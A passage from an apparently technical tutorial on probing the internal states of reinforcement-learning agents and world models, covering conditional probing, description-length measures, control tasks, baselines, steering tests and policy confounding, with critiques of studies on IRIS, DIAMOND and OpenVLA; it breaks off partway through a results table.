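Suppose one of the ball agent's units is −1 when the ball is about to turn left, +1 when it is about to turn right, and 0 otherwise. This unit encodes the turns, which are exactly what a linear decoder can't work out from the observation. But it is 0 in all 16 states where no turn is coming, so by itself it can't be used to tell the ball's next direction in those states. The table compares this unit with two other internal states by the R-squared of a linear decoder for the next direction.

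| Internal state | Score alone | Score alone minus observation's score | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the observation | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn signal only | 0.11 | −0.61 | 0.28 |
| Next direction | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Ordinary subtraction gives the turn signal a negative score. Conditional probing gives it the same score as the unit that holds the complete answer, which is reasonable because both supply the information missing from the observation.

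The choice of method has changed conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about parts of speech the layers of ELMo, an early language model, contain beyond what its word vectors provide. Ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer above the word vectors and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent drop between the layers came from losing information that was already in the word vectors.

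Conditional probing still needs a limited decoder. In a fully visible environment, a flexible decoder with enough data can predict the next state as accurately as possible from the observation alone, so adding the agent's internal state doesn't improve the prediction, however good the agent's model is. The 0.28 in the table appears only because the decoder is linear.

### Description length

A lookup table and a decoder that needs only a few examples may get the same score, although the lookup table had far more to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that difference by treating decoding as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have the internal states, but only Alice has the labels, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Good predictions shorten the message, but Bob doesn't start with a trained decoder,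 so the message also needs enough bits for him to get one.

In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any predictions. Both then train the same decoder on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat. The total length is

L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | their internal states),

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the decoder trained on the first i blocks. Decoders that learn from few examples give short messages. The variational version charges for the decoder's weights directly:

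L_var = KL(β‖α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|zᵢ)].

Here α is the distribution over the weights θ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far training moved the distribution away from α, and the other term measures prediction error.

In the ball example, suppose the label is the next state and Alice and Bob update their decoder after every label. With the lookup table, each label in the first cycle takes 4.17 bits, about 75 bits in all, and later labels take no bits. Sending 1,800 labels without learning anything would take about 7,500 bits. Now suppose the agent's internal state consists of two numbers, the ball's next position and next direction. A linear decoder has only a few weights to learn, and if four varied examples are enough, the message takes about 17 bits. Both decoders end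 with perfect scores, but the shorter message shows that the linear decoder had much less to learn.

The difference depends on the format of the agent's internal state as well as its content. If the agent had one unit for each possible next state, a linear decoder would again have to learn 18 separate correspondences, and the message would again take 75 bits. When the ball always rolls, a unit that is active only when (5, right) comes next is also active only when the ball is now in (4, right), so we could not tell from its activity whether it represents the present or the future.

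Voita and Titov found that description length can distinguish networks whose decoders are similarly accurate. They compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. On the first layer above those vectors, decoders for parts of speech reached 97.8% accuracy in the trained network and 95.7% in the random one. The description length, measured with an online code, was 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 kilobits for the random one, about 53% more.

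Description length still depends on how much data is sent. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that the amount of data can change which of two representations scores better. Suppose one internal state contains a guess at the ball's next direction that is right 90% of the time, and another contains only an arbitrary number identifying the current state. After five examples, a decoder predicts better from the guess. After a few cycles, a lookup table on the arbitrary numbers makes no errors, while the guess is still wrong 10% of the time. Whitney and colleagues therefore propose fixing the required error in advance and counting how many examples a decoder needs to reach it. This makes the standard of success explicit, although researchers still have to choose it.

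### Simple or flexible decoders

All these measures depend on the choice of decoder, so changing the decoder can change the verdict on the same agent. This is the main objection to them, and researchers have argued for opposite solutions.

Pimentel and colleagues argued for always using the best-performing decoder, however complex. Any decoder q gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|Z),

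where H_q is the decoder's average log-loss, and a better decoder brings the bound closer to the truth. They also denied that there is any difference, in terms of information, between a decoder's learning a task and a network's encoding the answer. That follows from their definition, but by the same definition the untrained agent encodes the ball's dynamics. The definition is therefore unsuitable for finding out what an agent has learned.

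In their own experiments, flexible decoders also fell short of the theoretical limit. In theory, BERT's output can't contain less information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors that ignore context. But when they trained flexible decoders on both in eleven languages, BERT did better in only five. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with the fixed vectors. They attributed such reversals to the difficulty of training a decoder on limited data. Even with the most flexible decoder, then, the results partly depended on how easy the information was to extract.

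Using only the simplest decoders can also mislead. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) found that under this restriction, BERT almost always appears to encode less grammar than an encoding that gives each word its own unit. It even appears to encode less than random word vectors do. This happens because a word's identity usually determines its part of speech, and these encodings make identity as easy to read as possible. The paper recommends fitting decoders over a range of complexity and reporting the best accuracy at each level.

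They also recommend harder targets. BERT and simpler encodings gave similar results when the decoder had to label individual words, but very different results when it had to reconstruct the grammatical structure of whole sentences. For an agent, the equivalent would be a target many steps ahead, such as the later positions of the colliding balls.

A more modest response is to accept that the result depends on the choice of decoder, and to say so. Hewitt and colleagues treat the decoder family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the information. An experiment can refute, for example, the claim that the next direction is a linear function of this layer. Linear decoders are also a natural choice here because a unit in the agent's next layer typically starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives. The rest of the network could therefore read the same information as directly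 as a linear decoder does, although it may not do so.

The choice between a simple and a complex decoder doesn't always matter. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) mentions several studies in which complex decoders scored higher than simple ones but ranked the networks in the same order. It adds that the order can reverse under other measures, including those based on control tasks, which test how well a decoder can learn arbitrary labels. Agreement between simple and complex decoders is therefore reassuring but not conclusive.

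### Good perception without dynamics

Even if everyone agreed on a decoder, easy extraction of the next state would not show that the agent had learned the dynamics. Suppose a ball agent has one unit for each of the 18 current states. It recognises every state perfectly but represents nothing about what happens next. A linear decoder still scores 1 on the next direction, because having a separate unit for each state lets the decoder learn the next direction for each one and store it in its 18 weights. The conditional gain over the raw observation is 0.28, the same as for the agent that had worked out the next direction.

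This objection also applies to realistic environments. An agent that sees images has to turn millions of pixels into a few objects and positions. Predicting the next state is much easier from those positions than from pixels, so comparison with a baseline decoder that gets only raw images will favour almost any agent with decent vision. Adding the true positions to the baseline's input would remove much of this advantage.

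The decoder scores in *PhyLatent* for a cube-moving robot arm show how extraction can become easier. The two world models are LeWorldModel and PhyLatent, which is LeWorldModel with several added training objectives. The table shows the linear decoder's R-squared for the current physical state at the 1% and 100% of training data given earlier and at the amounts in between.

| Share of the decoder's training data | LeWorldModel | PhyLatent |
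|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.268 | 0.610 |
| 5% | 0.633 | 0.836 |
| 10% | 0.694 | 0.854 |
| 25% | 0.727 | 0.866 |
| 100% | 0.744 | 0.874 |

PhyLatent's decoder did better with 5% of the data than LeWorldModel's did with all of it. To reach 0.7, PhyLatent's decoder needed between 1% and 5% of the data, while LeWorldModel's needed between 10% and 25%. LeWorldModel's decoder did not reach 0.8 even with all the data. Measured by the number of examples required, the physical state is several times easier to extract from PhyLatent.

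But the target in this table is the current state, so the result concerns perception. One of the added objectives also trained PhyLatent to make related physical quantities predictable from its encodings, so the paper treats the decoder's scores as a measure of readability, not as independent validation. The improvement was also uneven. With all the data, the score for the pose of the arm's gripper rose from 0.654 to 0.982, while the score for the cube's pose rose only from 0.779 to 0.789.

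In another task, Reacher, the model controls a jointed arm. PhyLatent's encodings described the arm's current state better than LeWorldModel's, but at the horizon used for planning, its predictions were no better at distinguishing what different actions would do. One test checked whether the encodings placed physically similar scenes closer together than dissimilar ones. LeWorldModel's encodings failed this test in 47.6% of comparisons and PhyLatent's in 33.5%. Another test compared pairs of actions taken from the same state and checked whether the predicted outcomes differed more for pairs whose real outcomes differed more. At the planning horizon, LeWorldModel failed in 15.5% of comparisons and PhyLatent in 15.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

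## Control conditions and what each one rules out

A decoder can score well even if the agent has no world model, because of what the agent observes, how its network is built or what the decoder itself has learned. Control conditions test these other explanations by repeating the experiment with one part removed or replaced, such as the network's training or the link between internal states and labels, and measuring how much of the score remains. No single control rules out every explanation, and a badly run control can make an agent look better than it is.

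### The agent's input

For the input baseline, researchers train the same kind of decoder on the agent's observations instead of its internal state. If it scores as well as the decoder trained on the internal state, the network hasn't made the target any easier for that kind of decoder to extract. Bush and colleagues used this baseline for their Sokoban agent, as did Molinari and colleagues for OpenVLA, a robot-control model that learned by imitating demonstrations.

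OpenVLA turns each camera image into embeddings, lists of numbers that its later layers process. Molinari and colleagues used decoders to predict how these embeddings would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. On all four sets of tasks and at every horizon, the decoders predicted better from the later layers' activations than from the current embeddings. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the score for each layer's activations was the best of several decoders, some of which also received the embeddings. The baseline score was chosen from fewer decoders, which received only the embeddings.

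Beating the input baseline shows that something in the network helped the decoder. It could be memory, good vision or simply the architecture.

### The agent's history

An agent with memory can use everything it has observed so far, so its internal state should also be compared with a record of earlier observations and actions. Suppose the ball agent observes only position and the ball always rolls. A linear decoder that receives only the current cell scores an R-squared of 0.04 on the ball's direction, and adding the previous cell raises the score to 0.72. An internal state that only stored the last two observations would therefore score far above the input baseline. Only a score above 0.72 would suggest that the network had also learned what happens at the ends of the row.

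Training a more powerful model on the full history shows what score is possible. Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network his agents used to identify the hidden automaton's state from the symbols. It was right every time, even on sequences four times as long as those it had trained on. Since the architecture could track the state, the agents' failures on the same tasks came from how they learned.

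Such a model can also fail for lack of data. Allchin's network underfitted an automaton that checks product barcodes when trained on the usual 10,000 samples, but reached perfect accuracy with 104,000. If he had stopped at 10,000, he might have blamed the architecture.

### The same network before training

The untrained-network baseline measures how much of the decoder's score comes from the architecture alone. Random layers compute many arbitrary combinations of their input, and a decoder can pick out the useful ones. A recurrent network with random weights also retains some information about earlier observations. Belinkov cites several studies in which decoders extracted significant information from random networks.

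The trained and untrained networks should process the same observations. If the untrained agent acts for itself, it will visit different states, and the comparison will reflect differences in the data as well as in the network. Bush and colleagues faced this problem when they decoded their Sokoban agent at successive points in its training. They collected a new dataset with each version of the agent, and the datasets differed in size because the agent's behaviour had changed.

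*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (2023) examines models trained on records of goal-directed behaviour, including one that must track the environment without seeing its intermediate states. It uses two baselines, an untrained network and a predictor that always outputs the initial state. The second is needed because much of an environment may never change, so a trained network could beat an untrained one just by remembering the starting layout better.

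If the agent began as a pretrained model, the right comparison is that model before reinforcement learning, not a network with random weights. Allchin also tested Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, on a hidden counter with seven states. Before any reinforcement learning, a linear probe identified the state with 0.87 accuracy, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. Two later versions of the agent from one training run both earned about 95% of the best possible reward, but the probe scored 1.00 on one and 0.68 on the other. Both scores are well above guessing, which would suggest that the agent had learned the state, but the first is only modestly better than the pretrained model's score and the second is worse.

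If a decoder is more accurate on a trained network than on its untrained version, the trained network has learned something that helps the decoder. It may have learned only to recognise objects, which would make almost any fact about the environment easier to decode.

### Shuffled labels

Researchers can also randomly shuffle the labels across the internal states and retrain the decoder. The shuffled labels have no real connection to the internal states, so the retrained decoder should do no better than guessing on held-out data. If the original decoder scores clearly higher, its score is unlikely to be due to chance. Molinari and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times for each of the 123 decoders that had scored above zero, and every decoder passed. But a decoder trained on the agent's input instead of its internal states would probably pass too.

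Whether a shuffled-label control exposes a leak depends on how the researchers shuffle the labels. In the earlier example of a leak, a decoder recovered the ball's weight from each episode's shade of grey. Shuffling the labels frame by frame would give a control score of about zero and leave the leak hidden. Swapping the weights between whole episodes would expose it, since the decoder could learn the new pairs of shade and weight as easily as the old ones.

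*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole trajectories of labels, keeping the order within each one, so the control also tests whether a decoder relies on position in the sequence. In one task, decoders predicted whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Those trained on the shuffled trajectories averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while those trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%, so position could not explain their success.

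Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divided each decoder's average error by that of a control decoder trained on shuffled targets, so a score of 100% is no better than the control. For DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, the error was mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. They also trained versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel that received one video frame at a time instead of three, which removes the direct evidence of motion. The velocity error then rose to about 130%. This is reassuring, because a decoder that still succeeded would be getting the answer from somewhere else.

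Shuffled labels can't measure how much the decoder learned by itself. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains decoders of increasing width on a robot policy's activations, using both true and shuffled labels for how much of the task remains. A wider decoder can memorise more of the shuffled labels in its training data, but this won't help it predict them for new frames. A large gap between the true-label and shuffled-label scores on new frames would therefore show that the activations contain information about progress. But a camera image of a nearly finished task also contains that information, so the decoder could have learned to work out progress itself.

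### Random but consistent labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented a random task that a decoder can learn. The real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. If "dog" drew "adverb", every "dog" was an adverb. The labels follow no grammatical rule, so the decoder can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They then defined

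selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for the first layer above the word vectors in the language model ELMo.

| Decoder | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

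All three decoders are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any set of labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer made the decoder much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably make it more selective.

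Selectivity can also differ when accuracy is nearly the same. The linear decoder scored 96.6% on ELMo's next layer and 96.3% on a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the random network. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the decoder relied more on word identity in the random network and more on learned features in the trained one.

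A control task could give each of the ball's 18 states a random but fixed successor. The lookup table from the previous section would score 100% on both the real and the random successors. Its selectivity would be zero, which correctly suggests that we can learn nothing about an agent from its success.

High selectivity is less conclusive, because real dynamics often follow simple rules that a decoder can learn from the input. In the earlier ball example, a linear decoder on the observation predicts the next position with an R-squared of 1. When the 18 next positions are randomly reassigned to the states, the same decoder scores about 0.12 on average. Selectivity is therefore 0.88, even though there is no agent. Detecting this problem requires an input baseline, because a control task can rule out memorisation but not a simple rule learned from the input.

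Control tasks also need states that recur. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of individual words and that it is less clear how to extend them beyond that. An agent that sees images may never see exactly the same one twice, so researchers would have to group similar states and give each group a random label. The size of the groups would affect how hard the task was.

### What control tasks actually measure

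Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the decoder could learn them. Li and colleagues tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on the random-weight copy mentioned in the previous section. If accuracy depended only on the decoder, it should have been about the same on both models. They compared two ordinary decoders with prompting, in which researchers train a short prefix to the input and GPT-2 itself gives the answer.

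| Method | GPT-2, real labels | GPT-2, control labels | Random copy, real labels | Random copy, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear decoder | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Every method's accuracy on the control task fell when the weights were random, so that accuracy depends on the network as well as the decoder. The two controls also give conflicting evidence about how much prompting learns by itself. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns the most. But with the real labels on the copy with random weights, it barely beats the 12.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which suggests that it learns the least.

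Hewitt and Liang's own results also support this. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the linear decoder's score on the control task: 75.7% on their random network, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Memorising was easiest on the random network, the opposite of the GPT-2 result. One likely reason is that their random network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2.

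Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between decoders on the same network. A difference in selectivity between networks or layers may mean that one makes individual inputs easier to identify. Researchers can make this visible by reporting accuracy on both the real and control tasks, and by running the control task on the untrained network too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks and decoders trained on random representations.

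### An agent with a different task

Even a trained network that beats all these baselines may encode the ball's position for reasons unrelated to its reward. To test this, researchers can train a second agent with the same architecture in the same environment but on another task. Suppose a lamp hangs above the row of cells, and the second agent earns reward for pressing a button when the lamp is lit. This task requires vision but not tracking the ball. If the ball's position is as easy to decode from this agent as from the original one, the original agent's reward probably didn't make it decodable.

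Belinkov describes an experiment on language models by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example used to train the networks, so it could not help with the task. Decoders could still learn to predict the property from the trained networks.

Like the untrained network, the second agent should process the observations that the original agent collected. A clear difference between the two agents would suggest that training on the original task led the network to encode the ball. Similar scores are harder to interpret if knowing where the ball is also helps with the second task. Neither result shows whether the agent uses the information.

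### Equal conditions for every decoder

All these comparisons assume that the decoders were tuned equally well. If researchers carefully tune the decoder for the internal states but train the baseline with default settings, the difference in scores may come from the tuning. Each decoder needs its own search for the best settings, with the same number of attempts and the same data.

A decoder trained on large images has many more weights than one trained on a few hundred activations, so it overfits more easily. Ridge regression, a common linear decoder, limits overfitting by adding α times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The best α depends on the number of inputs and their scale, so using the same α for every decoder doesn't treat them equally.

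The amount of data used to train the decoder can also change the result. Hewitt and Liang mention earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which decoders trained on plenty of data were almost equally accurate on trained and untrained networks. With less data, they were clearly more accurate on the trained network.

Braun sets a stricter standard for research on whether language models saw test questions during training, requiring the baseline to be the strongest classifier that anyone can build from the surface differences between the texts. For an agent that sees images, the equivalent would be a convolutional network, which is designed for images. A baseline that applies the same decoder to the input as to the internal states tests whether the agent's network made the target easier to extract, while the strongest possible baseline tests whether the target was available in the input at all. Researchers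 should state which baseline they ran.

The table assumes that decoding from the agent's internal state is clearly more accurate than the control. Some targets need further comparisons, such as the persistence baseline for future states and an action baseline for effects that the action alone may predict.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Input baseline | The decoder does as well from the current observation | Memory, architecture or general vision |
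| History baseline | The network only stores earlier observations and actions | The architecture processes them usefully without training |
| Untrained network | The architecture alone makes the target easy to extract | The network has learned only general skills such as vision |
| Shuffled labels | Chance and, if whole episodes are shuffled, some kinds of leakage | The input, the architecture or the decoder's own learning |
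| Control task | The decoder has memorised a label for each state | The decoder has learned a simple rule |
| Agent with another task | Any training in this environment would have the same effect | The agent encodes the target but doesn't use it |
| Equal tuning, dimension and data | One decoder had better conditions | Everything that the other controls test |

### The controls for IRIS and DIAMOND

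Xinyu Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* includes three of these controls and shows how hard they can be to interpret. It studies two Atari simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS encodes each frame as 16 tokens from a learned vocabulary of image patches, and a transformer predicts the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Zhang fitted ridge regressions and small neural networks to both simulators as decoders, and compared them with decoders trained on raw pixels, on a random model and on shuffled labels. The table gives R-squared for Breakout, using the best layer of each simulator.

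| Decoder's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | -1.21 | -1.22 | -1.14 | -1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | -0.51 | -0.49 | -0.53 | -0.52 |
| Raw pixels | -1.31 | -0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

A decoder can get near-perfect results for the paddle and the game's score from the pixels, so these results are not evidence that the simulators learned anything.

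The result for the ball looks more promising, but most of it comes from IRIS's image encoder. A linear decoder on the encoder's output already scores 0.83 on the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer adds only 0.02. The encoder's output is therefore the relevant input baseline for a claim about the transformer. Zhang suggests that the encoder locates objects while the transformer handles how they change over time. That may be true, but decoding the ball's current position can't test it. The ball's velocity or next position would be a better target.

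In Pong, linear decoders scored higher on the ball's position, 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. The paper reports baseline scores only for Breakout, so it is unclear how much of the increase is due to Pong's simpler images.

### Why the baselines are negative

The image contains the ball's position, since IRIS's encoder works from the same frames. In the open space between the bricks and the paddle, even a weighted sum of pixel brightness could give the ball's column. The raw-pixel score of -1.31 therefore means that the baseline decoder failed to find information that was there, which makes the score weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that the simulators extract structure that isn't trivially available in the image.

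Missing information would not normally produce such a low score. A decoder with no useful input can guess the mean and score about 0. The decoder here scored -1.31, so its mean squared error is 2.31 times the variance of the ball's position, far worse than guessing the mean. This usually happens when a decoder overfits its training data.

The shuffled labels also point to overfitting. When labels are unrelated to the inputs, an unpenalised linear decoder with p weights and n training examples has an expected held-out R-squared of roughly

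−p / (n − p).

Zhang used 10,000 frames and five-fold cross-validation, which trains the decoder on 8,000 frames and tests it on the other 2,000, five times over. With 8,000 training frames, one would expect a decoder with about 2,700 weights to score -0.5. Ridge regression can prevent such a low score if the penalty, α, is large enough, but Zhang set α to 1.0 for every input. A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, which is more than the number of training frames, so the pixel decoder was especially likely to overfit.

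The random model's score also suggests that the decoder may have been poorly fitted. It is -1.14 for the paddle, which a decoder can read almost perfectly from the pixels. Even if the random weights had destroyed that information, a well-fitted decoder would have scored about 0.

DIAMOND provides the clearest evidence that the negative pixel baseline doesn't show that the ball's position is missing from the pixels. The linear decoder's score for the ball's horizontal position was strongly negative in the early layers but high in the middle of the network. The middle layers get their information about the ball only through the early layers, so the early layers must contain it too. The decoder can therefore score strongly negative even where the information is present.

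The paper also doesn't report how it divided the frames into folds. If it assigned them at random, leakage between neighbouring frames could have inflated the scores for the ball. If it used consecutive blocks, each fold could contain patterns of missing bricks that the decoder had not seen in training, which might lower the pixel baseline's scores most. A convincing comparison would hold out whole episodes, choose a separate penalty for each input and add a convolutional network trained on the pixels. The current results show that the ball is easy to decode from both simulators, but not how much of that is due to what the simulators learned.

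### The steering test

Zhang also tried to show that IRIS uses the positions that the decoders found. The test added a multiple of the decoder's weights to the activations h in one of the transformer's middle layers:

h′ = h + αŵ,

where ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1 and α is now the size of the shift. Zhang then measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next tokens changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97 for both of the ball's coordinates and for the paddle. The paper takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

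Almost any direction would probably pass this test. For small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift along any direction that affects the output. The correlation between evenly spaced numbers starting at zero and their squares is also about 0.97. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random directions, which would have shown whether the decoder's direction was special.

KL divergence also doesn't show how the predictions changed. If IRIS uses the ball's encoded position, shifting that position to the right should make the ball appear further right in the next frame, but Zhang didn't test this. A shift of 40 along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the same shift along the ball's, which Zhang interprets as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But a shift of 40 might be within the normal range along one direction and far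 outside it along the other.

Zhang also replaced each of the 16 image tokens in turn. The results barely depended on whether the replacement was zero, an average or a random token, so the choice of replacement can't explain them. The most influential token covered part of the bricks and the score. The test shows which parts of the image affect the prediction, but not whether IRIS uses the position the decoder found.

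A decoder's weights can be a poor direction for steering even when the network does use the information. Suppose one unit holds the ball's position plus some noise, and another holds only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when the ball moves, only the first unit changes, so the activations move in the direction (1, 0). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a general formula for the best linear probe between two classes. Its weights are Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the classes' average activations and Σ is the within-class covariance. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the influence of noise but can turn the weights away from Δμ. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of steering, including along a probe's weights. The outputs changed, but no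 method consistently changed the model's success on new questions.

Taking the shift from another input can keep its size realistic. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) replaces an activation's component along the chosen direction with its value for a different input, then checks whether the output moves towards the output for that input. In Breakout, this would mean replacing the encoded ball position with the one from another frame and checking where the ball appears next.

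Random directions are still necessary because they can have real effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a language model along a random direction lowered its rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, steering along the probe's direction raised the rate by 23.7 points relative to the random direction, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 17.8.

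Allchin edited the decoded state of the automaton in his agents and checked whether each agent switched to the action that the new state called for. As a control, he made changes of the same size in random directions. In seven agents with extra training to predict the state, the edits produced the expected switch in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for the random changes. In five agents trained on reward alone for another task, the edits did so in 4–47% of cases and the random changes in 4–7%. The state was decodable in these five agents too, but in two of them, editing it had no more effect than a random change.

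## Telling the environment's dynamics from the agent's habits

On-policy data, collected while the agent acts as it normally would, depend on both the environment's dynamics and the agent's habits. A decoder can therefore predict the environment's future by predicting what the agent will do. It can also beat the input baseline and the untrained network this way, because the agent learned its habits in training.

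### The policy inside the prediction

When the agent chooses its own actions, the probability that state s is followed by s' is

P^π(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The first factor in each term is the agent's policy and the second is the environment's dynamics. A decoder trained on on-policy data learns only the total. If the agent always takes the same action in s, a single term is left and the data contain nothing about the others.

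Suppose an agent always steps right along a corridor. A decoder that predicts the agent's next position as "one cell to the right" makes no errors. If someone makes the agent step left, the prediction is off by two cells, because the decoder captured the agent's habit and not how steps change its position.

The confusion can also make a decoder on the internal state score far above the input baseline. Suppose the corridor forms a ring, and an instruction at the start of each episode sends the agent clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. The target is the change in position, +1 or −1. A decoder that receives only the agent's current cell has an R-squared of 0, because both directions are equally common in every cell. A decoder on the internal state scores 1, because the agent has to remember which way to walk. This perfect score doesn't show that the agent has learned the environment's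 dynamics, since its internal state may contain only the instruction.

### Habits in the agent's own representation

The agent's network can depend on its habits too. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and demonstrate it in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its location then reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal and still earn full reward. When the researchers added a patch of ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, no longer reliably chose the right goal.

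Such a representation predicts rewards and transitions correctly wherever the agent's policy takes it, but can fail elsewhere. Tests that use only on-policy data can't detect these failures. Even a decoder for the forgotten signal would appear to work, because on the usual paths it could infer the colour from the location.

More varied experience sometimes prevented the problem. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones during training kept it from failing on the ice, but random noise was not enough in another environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studied a version of the key task in which the agent could observe whether it had the key. Agents could still learn to rely on their location instead, so that when they started next to the door, they headed for it without the key. Agents trained on the estimated value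 of each action failed this way, but those trained on how much better an action was than the average for that state did not. All of these experiments used tiny grid worlds, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

### Action baselines and forced actions

The simplest remedy is an action baseline, a decoder that receives the observation and the action the agent chose. In the ring, this baseline scores 1, and decoding from the internal state no longer gives a higher score.

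An action baseline can be too strict when the agent remembers things it can't currently see. If the agent stops because it remembers a hazard around the corner, the action gives the baseline a clue about the hazard. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains that ordinary conditional probabilities give the true effects of actions if the learner can observe every common cause of the action and the outcome. The current observation may not meet this condition, but the agent's full internal state does for its next action, since only chance can otherwise affect the choice.

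To test predictions about actions the agent never takes, researchers have to record random or forced actions. They can let the agent act normally up to some moment, save its internal state, and then replace its next action. The saved state is still one the agent would normally have. In a simulator, they can return to the same moment and try each action.

They should also score the forced steps separately. Suppose someone forces the corridor agent to step left on 5% of its steps, and the variance of its position is about 8. The decoder that always outputs "one cell to the right" is wrong on every forced step, but its overall R-squared for the next position is still about 0.98. Its R-squared for the change in position is about −0.05.

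The strongest of these tests is action-conditioned prediction, in which the decoder receives the internal state and a stated action and has to predict what follows, including for actions the agent would have avoided. With several actions in a row, even this can go wrong. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. The average reward for "visit the forest, then hug" is therefore

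0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

But suppose the recorded agent hugged 90% of the teddy bears and 10% of the grizzlies. Then 90% of its hugs went to teddy bears, and a model that receives only the starting state and the two actions learns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

The second action reveals which bear the agent met. A decoder given a recorded sequence of future actions can similarly infer outcomes from those actions whenever the environment has some randomness.

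Choosing the whole sequence of actions in advance prevents this. Rezende and colleagues warn that a policy that ignores the state needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. A decoder experiment should need less, because the frozen agent can reach those situations by itself before the forced sequence begins.

### The OpenVLA study

OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, was not trained to predict how its surroundings change. Molinari and colleagues tested whether it had learned this anyway. They used 400 episodes, 100 from each of four sets of simulated tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, with 66,931 steps in total.

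At each step, they recorded activations at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 and averaged them across positions in the image. They fitted linear decoders and small neural networks to predict the change in the image embedding, which they also averaged. They split the data chronologically into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The chronological split avoids most of the leakage between neighbouring frames. The table gives the test R-squared of the best decoder that used activations.

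| Task set | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
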